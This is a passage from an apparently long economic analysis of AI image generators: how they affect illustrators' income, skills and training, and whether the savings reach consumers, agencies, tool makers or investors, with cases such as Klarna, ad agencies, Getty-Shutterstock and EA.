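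Buyers with no preference for human work as such can favor generated pictures. For *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned drawings from people and used Stable Diffusion to produce versions based on those drawings. Participants rated the AI versions as more creative and, in an auction, bid more for them when the pictures were landscapes. Errors in the pictures didn't deter them. However, the software had started from the commissioned drawings, so some of the creativity that participants rewarded was the artists' own.

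Artists who use generators for only part of a picture still face the penalty. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports an experiment in which people valued work less when the label mentioned AI, even if the software had only assisted a human artist. They gave the artist more credit if they had first seen art made by AI alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, found the same reaction to work written with AI's help. An illustrator who discloses a little AI use may lose part of her premium, while a rival who doesn't disclose it keeps the full premium.

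### Repairing generated pictures

Correcting generated pictures has become a separate kind of work. More than a third of the British illustrators surveyed in 2026 had been asked to copy, alter or redraw them.

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that correcting AI output is a trap for freelancers. Freelancers whom Rajpal's team interviewed said that clients now hire them for this work and pay less than they once paid for original work. Translators went through this earlier. As translation software improved, agencies began to send them machine drafts to correct, and paid less for this than for translating from scratch. But a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can take more care to fix than the original would have taken to translate.

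Repairing a generated picture can also take longer than the fee allows for. A client may think a label is nine-tenths finished and offer an illustrator £175 for half a day's work. But the file is a single flat image with the bottle, lettering and shadows merged, so she has to repaint the area around every correction. If that takes six hours, she earns £29 an hour instead of £50. Charging by the hour avoids this, if the client will accept an open-ended bill for fixing an image that cost three cents.

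Repair work may not last either. The Remote Labor Index now pairs each working agent with a second agent that inspects the files and sends them back for changes until it accepts them or the money runs out, which has improved the results. The failure of the automated judge suggests that this second agent misses a lot, but it does the same job as the repairer and is getting better. Rajpal expects correction itself to become a target for automation, and the jump from 17.9 to 41.3 per cent between two versions of Fable makes that plausible.

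### Losing skill, and never gaining it

Rajpal's larger worry is that repair work wears away the skills that would help freelancers find something better. Most freelancers have no employer to train them, so they learn on paid jobs, and a writer who spends the day removing machine errors isn't practising writing. Rajpal calls the effect compounding, because a freelancer who earns less from a skill also has less time and money to maintain it.

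The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews and on comparisons with translation and programming, and Rajpal didn't measure anyone's ability. For illustrators, the effect probably differs from one skill to another. Repainting a badly drawn hand is decent practice at drawing hands but teaches nothing about composition, because the software has already arranged the image. That is unfortunate, since illustrators would want to sell composition and invention once rendering is cheap.

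Beginners have a harder problem because they haven't developed their skills yet. D&AD (2026), a British organisation best known for its design and advertising awards, gathered the views of 197 creative leaders and concluded that the entry-level jobs that trained earlier generations are disappearing. AI now does the repetitive work that juniors used to learn from. The leaders' views don't measure how many jobs have gone, and the junior job market was already poor for other reasons, as in games.

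Image generators could plausibly make it unprofitable for studios to train junior artists. Suppose a studio pays a junior £28,000 a year and could buy her routine work elsewhere for £24,000, so training her costs £4,000. After a year she is worth £10,000 a year more to the studio than she is paid, and juniors stay two more years on average before a rival hires them, so the studio gets £20,000 back. If a generator can do the same routine work for £4,000, training her costs £24,000 and the studio loses £4,000 on each junior it hires. Each studio would then rather hire experienced artists from the others, but if they all do that, the supply of experienced artists will eventually run out.

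D&AD suggests rebuilding junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. This could work for art directors, who mostly choose and comment on work. For illustrators, it assumes that people can learn to spot a badly drawn shoulder without having drawn several hundred shoulders themselves. Some probably can, but nobody will know how many until a generation has trained this way.

The shortage might also correct itself. If experienced artists become scarce, their pay should rise, and more people will train at their own expense. Many illustrators have always learned that way, by drawing for pleasure and posting the results, and the less productive half of Pixiv's illustrators posted more after the generators arrived. But it takes years to become good, so the higher pay would have to last long enough for beginners to trust it. The best agent's score on paid freelance projects rose from 2.5 to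 41.3 per cent in about a year, so a nineteen-year-old choosing a career in 2026 may reasonably decide not to count on AI remaining unable to do the rest.

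## Pass-through: the argument that savings reach consumers

A publisher that gets a cover for £268 instead of £700 saves £432. It can keep the money, spend it on something else or charge readers less. Economists call the share of a change in a seller's cost that appears in the price pass-through. If the cost of supplying each copy falls by £1 and the price falls by 60p, pass-through is 60 per cent.

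The usual economic case for image generators is that competition pushes pass-through up, so the money that artists lose ends up with the people who buy books, games and beer. The argument needs six premises:

1. Image generators cut the cost of a usable picture.
2. The image buyer gets the saving, rather than the artist, an agency or the tool maker.
3. The saving lowers a cost that governs the product's price.
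4. The image buyer's rivals have the same saving and compete on price.
5. The saving is large beside the product's price.
6. Consumers value the product as much as before.

If all six hold, consumers pay noticeably less for something they like just as much. The argument usually fails at the third. Clients pay for most commercial art once, however many copies they sell, but prices depend mainly on the cost of supplying one more copy.

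### The saving on each picture

Even for a print-size image, 4,096 pixels square, Google charged only 15.1 cents in August 2026, and half that if the buyer could wait for batch processing. The doubt about the first premise concerns the labour still needed.

*Beyond Generation* (2026) compares two ways of making a professional picture book with 15 illustrations. Using a generator cut the work by 85 per cent, from 2,162.8 hours to 320.4. Finishing by hand took 235 of the remaining hours. Even if the software's part of the job took no time, the saving would only rise to 89 per cent.

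The conventional method in this comparison took 144 hours a picture. At £50 an hour, the pictures for the book would cost about £108,000, and few publishers could spend that much. The new method still took 21 hours a picture, so an illustrator who normally finishes one in 20 hours would save no time with it, though her pictures are presumably less elaborate.

But a publisher can go back to hiring illustrators if the staff time spent on generated covers costs more than an illustrator would. Clients who keep using generators are therefore probably saving money, though some of the saving may come from accepting worse pictures.

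### Who gets the saving first

An illustrator who works faster with AI doesn't have to tell her client, and if her fee stays the same, she keeps the saving and the publisher has nothing to pass on to consumers. An advertising agency that quotes one price for a whole campaign can also keep the saving until the client asks for a new quote. In a survey for *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), 66 per cent of creative professionals reported higher earnings with AI.

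The survey probably overstates how many artists manage this. Its respondents were well disposed to AI, with about 80 per cent thinking it would enhance creativity. In the workplace survey, more than half of the visual artists said AI had reduced their income. An illustrator can't keep her old fee for long if her clients can generate pictures themselves or hire somebody who passes on the saving.

The tool maker could also take it. *Flattening Supply Chains* (2025) sets out a model in which a middleman and consumers can both use generative AI to make content, and a supplier charges them for it:

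charge for using the tool = ν × g(w)

Here g(w) is the cost of making content of quality w by hand, ν is the supplier's price as a fraction of that cost, and ν* is the supplier's own cost as a smaller fraction of it. If a handmade cover costs £700, a supplier with no rivals could set ν at 0.9 and charge £630. The publisher would then save £70, even if the supplier's own cost were a few pence.

Competition makes it difficult for companies that sell image generators to keep the savings by charging high prices. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that the price of a given level of ability in language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. The market for image generators may be less competitive, but Stable Diffusion has been free to download since 2022. OpenAI's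 *Pricing* lists an older image model, gpt-image-2, at half the rate per token of the newest one.

Suppliers might raise prices later if customers found it hard to leave. A 2025 version of the study by Demirer and colleagues found that most firms mainly use one model, but that the leading models changed often. The sums are small in any case. The publisher in the £268 example spent less than £3 on generating images, so its supplier would have to raise prices more than a hundredfold to take the £432.

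### Pass-through when the picture is the product

Suppose fans pay £150 for a portrait of a character, and a generator saves the artist £60 worth of time on each one. She sells each portrait only once, so the saving lowers her cost per copy. How much of the £60 reaches the fan depends on the competition she faces and on how fans respond to prices.

Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, worked out how much of a tax on each item sold ends up in its price. The same formulas apply to any change in the cost of supplying one more item. Under perfect competition, where many sellers offer the same thing and none can influence the price, the formula is

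pass-through = 1 / (1 + eD/eS)

Here eD is the price elasticity of demand. The elasticity of supply, eS, is the percentage increase in the quantity sellers offer when the price rises by one per cent. If artists have plenty of spare hours, a slightly higher price leads them to offer many more portraits, so eS is very large, eD/eS is close to zero and fans get nearly the whole saving. If artists are fully booked, eS is small and the artists keep most of the saving. With eD at 2 and eS at 4, pass-through is two-thirds, or £40 of the £60.

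A monopolist, a seller with no close rivals, chooses the price. If the per-copy cost is the same for every copy, pass-through depends on the shape of demand:

- With linear demand, where each extra £1 on the price loses the same number of buyers, pass-through is 1/2.
- With a constant elasticity e, pass-through is e/(e − 1).

With linear demand, a seller's most profitable price is halfway between the per-copy cost and the lowest price at which nobody buys, so a £1 fall in cost lowers the price by 50p. With a constant elasticity of e, the most profitable price is the per-copy cost times e/(e − 1). The elasticity must be above 1, because otherwise the seller could always earn more by raising the price. At an elasticity of 3, the price is one and a half times the cost, so a £1 fall in cost lowers the price by £1.50.

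When pass-through exceeds 100 per cent, the seller gains as well as the buyer. She charges a fixed percentage on top of her cost, so her margin in pounds shrinks when her cost falls, but the lower price attracts enough extra buyers to raise her total profit. The table applies each case to the portrait.

| Who sells the portraits | Price after a £60 saving | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar artists with hours to spare | £90 | 100% |
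| Many similar artists who are busy (eD = 2, eS = 4) | £110 | 67% |
| One artist without rivals, linear demand | £120 | 50% |
| One artist without rivals, constant elasticity of 3 | £60 | 150% |

The competitive formula is exact only for small changes, so the £110 is approximate. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that the realistic shape of demand depends on the product, with higher pass-through for niche products whose value varies enormously from person to person, and lower pass-through for useful products that save everyone about the same amount. A portrait of someone's elf character is a very niche product, so its pass-through is probably on the higher side.

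Most markets fall between the two extremes. If demand is linear and the per-copy cost constant, the general formula simplifies to 1/(1 + θ), where θ measures how weak competition is, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopolist. For n identical firms that each decide how much to produce, θ is 1/n, so four such firms would pass on 80 per cent of a saving. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2021) corrects some of Weyl and Fabinger's other formulas, on outside competition and on charging different customers different prices, but does not change the ones used here.

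In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) simulated two sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. When their per-unit costs fell by 30 per cent, one passed on 56 per cent of the saving through lower prices and the other 44 per cent. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the programs could move prices only in steps half as large as the cost cut, and in most of the simulated markets they were still changing prices late in the test. Tadigotla also warns against applying the percentages to real firms. But the simulation illustrates that two rivals with identical savings needn't pass on all of them.

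### Why a cheaper cover leaves the price alone

A novel's cover differs from a portrait because it is a one-off cost. The publisher's profit is

profit = (P − c) × Q − F

where P is the price, c the per-copy cost, Q the number of copies sold at that price, and F the one-off costs, including the cover. Because F is the same at every price, the price that gives the largest (P − c) × Q also gives the largest profit, whether the cover cost £700 or nothing.

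Suppose a novel costs £2 a copy to print and deliver, nobody would buy it at £18, and each £1 below that price adds 500 buyers. The table compares a cheaper cover with cheaper printing.

| | £700 cover, £2 printing | £268 cover, £2 printing | £700 cover, £1 printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | £10 | £10 | £9.50 |
| Copies sold | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,250 |
| Profit before other one-off costs | £31,300 | £31,732 | £35,425 |

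The cheaper cover adds £432 to the publisher's profit and gives readers nothing. Cheaper printing lowers the price by 50p, raises the publisher's profit by £4,125 and leaves readers about £2,060 better off in total, so pass-through of one half doesn't mean that the publisher and its readers split the saving equally. A monopolist gains at least the full saving on the copies it was already selling, and consumers gain something on top of that because the lower price removes part of the harm from monopoly pricing.

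Film prices show that one-off costs have little to do with what each customer pays. *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries* (Bakker, 2012) used industry figures to estimate that a typical Hollywood film of the 1990s brought in $5.50 a viewing at the cinema, $3 on video, 70 cents on pay television and 15 cents on free television. The film cost the same to make in every case, and because studios had already spent that money, they charged each audience roughly what it would pay.

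Some firms don't choose prices this way. A small publisher may add up all its costs, divide by the copies it expects to sell and add a margin. It would then cut the price of the novel by about 11p after getting the cheaper cover. This would barely reduce its profit, because small price changes near the best price have little effect. At £9.90, for example, it would sell 4,050 copies and make only £5 less than at £10. The publisher could therefore pass on a small saving out of habit or goodwill, but competition isn't forcing it to, and it could just as easily leave the price at £10.

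One-off costs matter more before the publisher commits. Bakker defines a sunk cost as one a firm can't recover when it leaves the business, but a publisher can still avoid the cost of a cover it hasn't commissioned. If it expects a poetry collection to earn £500 above printing costs, it won't publish with a £700 cover but might with a £268 one. Cheaper pictures can therefore change which products exist, and new products put downward pressure on the prices of existing ones.

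### Competition through new products

If a game sells 500,000 copies at $30 and its concept art costs $300,000, the art costs 60 cents a copy, or 2 per cent of the price. If image generators halve that cost, the studio saves 30 cents a copy but has no reason to change the price of a game already on sale.

Over several years, the saving could attract more studios. The economist Steven Salop's model of such a market places products around a circle, with each customer choosing the one that offers the best mix of price and closeness to her taste. Firms keep entering until they only just cover their costs, and the price is then

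P = c + √(t × F / N)

where N is the number of customers and t measures how much they dislike a product further from their taste. As before, c is the per-copy cost and F the one-off cost of each product.

Suppose the whole game costs $10 million to develop, and each copy costs $10 to supply because of store commission and customer support. A $20 margin on 500,000 copies exactly covers development. Halving the cost of concept art lowers development costs by 1.5 per cent. The margin is proportional to the square root of development costs, so it falls by about 0.75 per cent, to $19.85, and the price falls from $30 to $29.85.

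So competition eventually passes on about 15 of the 30 cents. The other 15 go towards about 0.75 per cent more games, each selling slightly fewer copies. Whether players benefit from the extra games depends on how much they value the choice.

This is a favourable case, because Salop assumed that new products are spaced evenly and compete with their neighbours. Many small games by solo developers may put no pressure on the price of a game with a $10 million budget. Publishing has the same problem, since a reader waiting for the fourth book in a series won't switch to another author's novel to save 50p. Copyright gives the publisher a small monopoly on each title. Savings are more likely to reach people who buy birthday cards, since they can easily choose a similar card instead.

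The premise that rivals get the same saving is easier to defend than the premise that they compete on price. Anyone can buy the same generators, so few firms have a cost advantage. Some sellers refuse to use them, as Larian did for concept art, but they usually compete by advertising the refusal.

### Competition through quality

Rival studios may spend the savings on better games instead of lowering prices. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because the firm decides how much to spend, and sunk because it can't get the money back. Development budgets and advertising are the usual examples.

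The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, used the idea to explain why some industries remain dominated by a few firms as their markets grow. A bigger market usually has room for more firms. But if most customers choose the better product, a bigger market also makes it worthwhile to spend more on quality, and rivals have to match the spending or lose customers. Budgets then rise with sales, so the number of firms may not increase.

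Bakker's example from early cinema shows how strong the incentive to spend more on production can be. He imagines a 700-seat cinema with fixed costs of $500 a week. A film that fills every seat takes $1,960 at the box office, so the cinema can pay $1,200 in rent and make $260. A film with half the budget that sells half as many tickets takes $980, so the cinema can pay at most $220 in rent and still make $260. By doubling the budget, the producer gets more than five times as much rent.

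In such a market, a producer who halves the cost of scenery will probably build twice as much of it. Bakker describes American film-makers raising budgets continuously from the mid-1910s, and thinks a similar race probably began in video games in the mid-1990s. If games still work this way, a studio that saves $150,000 on concept art is more likely to order more environments than to lower its prices. The studios that tested Wang and colleagues' design tool seemed to want more exploration.

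Bakker also argues that these races leave room for a second market of cheap niche products, whose makers don't try to match the big budgets. Large studios could spend their savings from image generators on more elaborate games, while small ones could use theirs to release games they otherwise couldn't afford to make.

Consumers can gain from a quality race if firms spend the extra money on something consumers enjoy, but they gain much less if firms spend it on taking customers from each other. For example, if every brewery replaces one poster with 20 generated advertisements, the breweries may sell the same amount of beer at the same price, and consumers would get only more advertising.

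Price competition alone doesn't always benefit consumers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI model. When the costs of computing and preparing data are low, stronger price competition leaves consumers worse off, because lower prices reduce the reward for quality and firms invest so much less in it that the loss outweighs the savings. Stronger competition on quality always helps consumers in this model, and sometimes lowers prices as well, because the AI supplier may respond by charging the firms less. The model concerns software services rather than pictures, but a publisher in a price war would have the same incentive to spend less on cover art.

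### A saving of 30 cents

Even complete pass-through wouldn't make most products much cheaper, because images account for a small part of their price. The figures below are invented.

| Product | Cost of pictures | Copies | Price | Picture cost per copy | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, concept art only | $300,000 | 500,000 | $30 | 60 cents | 2% |
| Novel, cover | £700 | 4,000 | £10 | 17.5p | 1.75% |
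| Self-published novel, cover | £700 | 200 | £10 | £3.50 | 35% |
| Custom portrait | £150 | 1 | £150 | £150 | 100% |

If the concept art cost nothing and the studio passed on all the savings, each player would save 60 cents. Small savings add up, and halving the cost of concept art would save $150,000 in total, even split among half a million players. But concept artists would no longer earn that money, so players as a group would gain at most what a few artists lost.

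Small savings may not lower the price at all. Games often sell for $29.99 and paperbacks for £9.99, and few companies would abandon a familiar price to take off 15 cents. Savings on different tasks could add up to a larger cut, though. If AI lowered the whole cost of developing the game by 40 per cent, including programming and testing, the price in Salop's model would fall from $30 to about $25.50, mostly because of savings on work other than art.

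The cover accounts for more than a third of the self-published novel's price only because the author sells so few copies. It is still a one-off cost, so a cheaper cover gives her no reason to charge less than £10, though it might determine whether she publishes the book. Pictures are both a large share of the price and a per-copy cost only in products made for one customer, such as portraits, personalised children's books and wedding invitations.

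### When the cheaper product is worth less

A lower price helps consumers only if they like the product about as much as before. Economists measure their gain with consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus what the buyer did pay. Suppose a reader would pay up to £12 for a £10 novel, giving her a surplus of £2. If a generated cover makes the book worth only £11.50 to her and the price falls by 10p, her surplus drops to £1.60. She would be 40p worse off, even though the price index would record a gain.

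For most products, this objection is weak. Players never see most concept art, and a generated picture beside a news article made little difference to demand in the British newsletter experiment. Some buyers get a better picture than before, because the seller previously used clip art.

Cheap pictures can also hurt people who don't buy them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models customers who choose between human-made and AI-generated work. For somebody who buys human-made work,

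net benefit = θq − p − Φ(D)

Here θ is how much the customer cares about quality (a different θ from Weyl and Fabinger's), q is the quality of the work, p is its price, and Φ(D) is the harm from D pieces of AI-generated content in the market, such as the time spent searching past them. As generation gets cheaper, the price of human-made work falls too, but D rises. If the harm increases steeply enough with D, society ends up worse off even though every price has fallen.

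That conclusion depends on how steep the increase is, which can't be determined from the theorem, but the model gives a good reason not to judge consumers' gains by prices alone.

Portraits come closest to meeting all the other premises, but their buyers are also the most likely to care how the picture was made. A fan who would pay up to £170 for a portrait by an artist charging £150 gets a surplus of £20. If a generated portrait is worth £40 to her and costs almost nothing, she switches and is about £20 better off, with no seller in between to keep part of the saving. Another fan would pay £300 for the artist's version and also values a generated one at £40. She stays with the artist and gains only if the artist's price falls. She could lose if so many customers switch that the artist stops taking commissions.

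## Who has kept the savings so far

In theory, most image buyers have little reason to pass their savings on, unless each picture goes to a single customer. Events since 2022 seem to fit that, but hardly anyone has studied the prices consumers pay. A company's announcement that it has saved money doesn't show that it passed the savings on. Better evidence would be a price that fell relative to the prices of similar products whose makers had no use for the tools.

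### Klarna's $10 million

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, was among the first to put a figure on its savings. In May 2024 it said AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing (Reuters, *Klarna using GenAI to cut marketing costs by $10 million annually*, 2024). Pictures accounted for $6 million of this. The other $4 million came from spending less on outside suppliers such as translators and social media agencies, according to Payments Dive. Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, said AI had also removed the need for stock pictures.

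Klarna generated more than 1,000 pictures in the first quarter of 2024, or about 4,000 a year at that rate, so its claimed saving of about $6 million a year comes to roughly $1,500 per picture. That is believable if the pictures replaced photo shoots, but far too high if they replaced stock pictures. Klarna also said it was making more pictures than before, and valuing all of them at the old cost would count savings on pictures it would never have ordered. If half of the 4,000 were extra, the real saving would be about $3 million.

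The tool makers can't have kept much of this saving. If Klarna made 100 attempts for every picture it used, at 21 cents each (the price of the top-ranked model in autumn 2026), its 4,000 pictures would cost $84,000, or 1.4 per cent of the $6 million.

Klarna told Digiday that it was putting the savings into areas such as paid media, which means buying more advertising space. So some of the money that used to go to photographers and agencies went to companies that sell advertising space. Search engines and social networks mostly sell it by auction, so if every advertiser saves on pictures and bids with the money, the price goes up and the platforms end up with much of the saving. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

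Even if Klarna had passed on the full $10 million, its customers would hardly have noticed, because that was less than 0.4 per cent of its 2024 revenue of about $2.8 billion. Klarna later reversed its use of AI in customer service. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cutting costs had lowered the quality of that service, and the company started hiring people for the work again. He wasn't talking about pictures, and it isn't clear how much of the $6 million saving has lasted.

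### Advertising agencies and their clients

Most large advertisers buy pictures through an agency, and the type of contract largely decides who gets the saving. For example, an agency might charge £10,000 for a campaign that takes 100 hours of work and costs the agency £7,000. If image generators cut the work to 60 hours and the software costs £300, the agency's total cost falls to £4,500.

| | Before | Client pays by the hour | Fixed fee | Fixed fee, cut by 25% |
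|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | £10,000 | £6,000 | £10,000 | £7,500 |
| Agency's cost | £7,000 | £4,500 | £4,500 | £4,500 |
| Agency's profit | £3,000 | £1,500 | £5,500 | £3,000 |
| Client's share of the £2,500 saving | | 160% | 0% | 100% |

When a client pays by the hour, its bill falls by more than the agency's costs do, because the client also stops paying the agency's profit on the 40 hours saved. Brinsa (2026), in *Faster Work, Smaller Invoice*, calls this a discount that the agency gives for nothing in return. Under a fixed fee, the agency keeps the whole saving until the client negotiates a lower fee.

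In September 2026 the World Federation of Advertisers, which represents large advertisers, reported that marketers had largely abandoned fees based on labour, according to MediaPost's *WFA* (2026). The federation's Laura Forcetti said that clients care about the quality of the work rather than the hours it took. That is reasonable, but it means that clients no longer see when the hours fall. A MediaPost column, *Out Of The Frying Pan, Into The Opaque Margin Fire* (2026), describes agencies changing their contract terms to avoid losing margin.

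In WFA's *Future of Agency Remuneration*, a late-2024 survey of more than 80 multinationals, 58 per cent expected to pay less where agencies used AI. But 61 per cent expected agency fees as a whole to rise over three years, because they planned to pay more for strategy and technical talent. The survey covered only fees paid to media agencies, which mostly plan and buy advertising space, so it is a weak guide to fees for pictures.

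Some clients have asked for the savings. Petal Gangurde of XYXX Apparels, an Indian clothing brand, told Storyboard18 that the company wants its agencies to "provide more assets or pass on production savings". A client that accepts more pictures for the same fee pays less per picture but saves no money, so it has no savings to pass on to its customers.

By spring 2026 most of these clients seem to have received little of the savings. In April a Gartner analyst told Modern Retail (2026) that marketing chiefs reviewing their agency contracts were "still not seeing the cost savings in terms of fee". That month the research firm Forrester and the 4As, an American association of agencies, polled nearly 200 senior agency staff. Their report describes agencies as "harvesting the productivity of AI for margin", according to MediaPost's *4As, Forrester* (2026). About 81 per cent of the agencies used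 generative AI to make staff more productive, while only 6 per cent treated it as a service to sell.

Some agencies even charge extra for AI. Brinsa summarises a Digiday survey in which 70 per cent of respondents said AI had saved costs by making tasks more efficient, and 31 per cent charged an additional fee for adding AI to existing services. The survey had only 30 respondents, so 31 per cent is about nine people. The agencies also had new costs, and 31 per cent said introducing AI had cost more than they expected.

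Agency Management Institute (2026), which advises agency owners, reports that clients don't expect lower fees when an agency uses AI and would rather have better ideas. This conclusion suits the institute's customers, but it may still be true of the smaller clients who buy advice more than pictures, and it would help explain why so few fees have come down.

These surveys leave out clients who stopped using an agency for the work. In Basis' *2026 Advertising Agency Report* (2026), 65.3 per cent of agencies said that clients had moved work in-house in the past twelve months. Basis sells software to agencies, and the figure covers every kind of work and any reason for moving it. A client that makes its own pictures saves the agency's fee, less what its own staff and software cost, and no survey of fees would record that saving. Forrester's *As AI Use Expands, B2B Marketers Become More Selective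 About Agency Spend* describes the same trend among firms that sell to other firms, where the share of marketers who expected agency budgets to rise fell by 13 percentage points in a year. Looking only at agencies' fees therefore understates how much of the saving advertisers get.

Competition between agencies would also push fees down if clients compare quotes, and on bigger projects they normally ask for three. Foster (2026), in *WPP Production tries to squeeze out production companies*, reports that the advertising group WPP wants its staff to "actively convince" clients to use its own production arm, even when the client has asked for three quotes. A client who agrees won't find out what a rival with the same tools would have charged.

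None of the five big advertising groups in Brinsa's *Fact Brief* (2026) discloses how it divides the savings from AI between profit, reinvestment and lower fees. The groups are Publicis, Omnicom, WPP, dentsu and Havas, and all five call AI central to their strategy. Two are growing, one is growing slowly and two are shrinking, but Brinsa warns that there is no evidence that AI is the cause. He compiled the brief from company results and trade press with an AI model's help.

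Agency contracts run for several years, so clients who renewed in 2023 could bargain over AI two years before clients who renewed in 2025. A researcher could use this gap to measure how agencies and clients have split the savings. The researcher could compare the two groups' fees for one fixed task, such as a product picture in ten sizes, and check the difference against their fees for a task that software can't do, such as staffing a live event. The firms that audit agency fees for advertisers probably have enough contracts to try it.

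That would still trace the savings only as far as the advertiser. A campaign is a one-off cost, so a brewery that pays £2,500 less for one has no more reason to cut the price of its beer than a publisher with a cheaper cover has to cut the price of a book. Testing whether consumers gain would mean comparing the prices of products with large budgets for images, such as cosmetics, with those of similar products that firms hardly advertise. The effect would be tiny compared with that of changes in ingredient costs, which may be why nobody has tried.

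### Stock pictures

In January 2025 Getty agreed to buy Shutterstock, another of the biggest stock libraries, for about £245 million in cash plus shares. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal in 2025 and 2026. Its final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), is the best official evidence on where stock-library customers' money has gone.

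Both companies' stock-picture revenue and downloads had been falling since at least 2023, and Shutterstock's were falling faster. Half of the large customers the CMA spoke to had cut their spending on stock. One had cut its combined spending with the two companies by nearly 50 per cent in three years. Apart from one former customer, none planned to stop buying altogether. So image buyers have kept some money, at the expense of the libraries and the artists who supply them. On a site that pays its sellers a third of the price, each $100 a customer stops spending costs the artists about $33 and the library about $67.

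These customers also downloaded less, so their lower spending doesn't show that prices fell. Getty said its price per editorial picture (photographs of news, sport and celebrities) had fallen in Britain, and argued that this showed strong competition. The CMA wasn't persuaded that competition explained the fall. More customers had taken out subscriptions, which cost less per picture, and some may have been buying lower-quality pictures. Production costs and customers' ability to pay may also have changed.

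The average price of a stock picture can mislead in the same way. If a customer who buys five single pictures a month at $10 each switches to a $30 monthly subscription and downloads ten, her average price per picture drops by 70 per cent, from $10 to $3, although no price has changed. If the artists get a third in both cases, their monthly income from her falls from about $17 to $10, and from about $3.30 to $1 per download. She saves $20 a month and gets five more pictures. Image generators played no part in this unless the library introduced the subscription to compete with them.

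Other customers get pictures through design software from companies such as Adobe and Canva, which include stock pictures and image generation at little or no extra cost. In the CMA's survey of Getty's and Shutterstock's customers, 44 per cent had used Adobe's software to create AI content in the past year, compared with 17 per cent who had used Shutterstock's AI tools and 1 per cent who had used Getty's. Some of the money that customers used to spend on stock pictures may therefore have gone to toolmakers through design subscriptions.

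The owners of the libraries haven't done well out of this. The companies told the CMA that their share prices had fallen by about 60 per cent between 2023 and January 2026. They expected the merger to save $150 to $200 million a year, mostly in their stock businesses, and claimed that customers would benefit. The CMA found no convincing evidence of how large those benefits would be or how customers would receive them. It still accepted the merger of the stock businesses, because it expected Adobe, Canva and the makers of image generators to keep prices in check. It objected only to the loss of competition in editorial pictures, and cleared the deal on condition that Shutterstock sold its editorial business.

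Getty then abandoned the merger, as the CMA announced on 7 July (*Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, 2026). By October Getty was in bankruptcy court. If more libraries fail, the remaining ones will have fewer rivals, and customers who need real photographs could lose some of what they have gained.

Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether generators made stock pictures cheaper. Goldberg and Lam's study couldn't show this because the site they studied charged one price for everything. Editorial pictures would make a decent comparison group, since a newspaper can't use a generated photograph of yesterday's match. A researcher could compare what the same customers, on the same type of plan, paid per download for stock and for editorial pictures before and after 2022. The CMA has revenue and download figures for stock from 2018 to 2024, but it removed them from the published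 report as commercially sensitive.

### Payments for training data

Some of AI companies' spending goes to picture libraries, which license their collections for training. *The Silent Collapse* (2025), an article republished by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, puts Shutterstock's income from this licensing at $104 million and says the company expects $250 million by 2027. The article dates the $104 million to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another. If 2024 is right, the licensing income was about 11 per cent of Shutterstock's $935.3 million revenue that year, which makes the fall in its ordinary picture sales harder to see in the total.

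Shutterstock and Adobe pay contributors whose pictures they use to train their own generators, but neither publishes what a typical artist receives. A rough calculation suggests the amount is small. If a library with 500 million pictures earned $104 million a year from training licences and passed 30 per cent to its contributors, each picture would earn about 6 cents. An illustrator with 2,000 pictures in the library would get about $125, less than half a day's pay at the rate British illustrators typically quote.

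That would be a reasonable bonus on top of steady sales but poor compensation for losing them. It might not last, either, because according to the article, an AI company that has trained its model may not need to pay again, while the artist keeps competing with that model. An illustrator who has never sold through a library gets nothing from these deals, even if a developer trained on pictures from her website.

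Artists who can refuse a deal have more bargaining power. An illustrator whose work a developer wants could set her own fee, but most libraries accept pictures on standard terms, and one contributor can leave a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures without affecting its value. Measuring how much of the saving reaches artists this way would require payment records from a sample of contributors, including those whose sales had fallen most. An average would be misleading because so many contributors upload a few pictures and then stop.

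### Electronic Arts and its lenders

The buyers of one large games company reportedly expect to keep the savings from AI as profit. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and two American investment firms, Silver Lake and Affinity Partners, agreed to buy Electronic Arts (EA), which makes Battlefield and The Sims, for $55 billion, including about $20 billion of debt. 80 Level's *Electronic Arts' New Owners Reportedly Bet on AI to Boost Its Profits* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the buyers were counting on AI to cut EA's costs and "significantly boost EA's profits in the coming years".

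Pictures are probably a small part of the savings EA's buyers reportedly hope to get from AI. GamesRadar's *EA's new buyers reportedly hope AI can be used to cut operating costs* noted that it was unclear what EA would use AI for. The summary of the Financial Times' *Electronic Arts buyout shows how the private equity game has changed* (2025) mentions replacing software engineers and trimming an annual research and development bill of $2 billion. If concept art took 3 per cent of that bill, halving its cost would save $30 million.

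The deal closed on 4 August 2026. Four days later EA told its lenders that it planned to cut $700 million a year, according to tbreak's *EA Promised Its New Saudi Owners $700M in Cuts*. EA described $170 million of this as "organizational efficiencies", which the Bloomberg journalist Jason Schreier took to mean mass layoffs. EA hasn't said how much of the total depends on AI. In an earlier sale of the debt, lenders saw an earnings figure of $3.4 billion, which included about $400 million of savings that EA had not yet made, according to Octus, which covers debt markets.

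Lenders who rely on those savings are assuming that players won't get them. Schreier put EA's annual interest at about $1.8 billion and its earnings at about $1.5 billion, a gap of $300 million. On those figures, EA could pass on at most $400 million of its $700 million and still cover the interest. It has more room on the lenders' more generous measure of earnings, but every dollar passed on to players would still make the loans riskier. Schreier told the BBC that the debt could lead to more aggressive ways of charging players.

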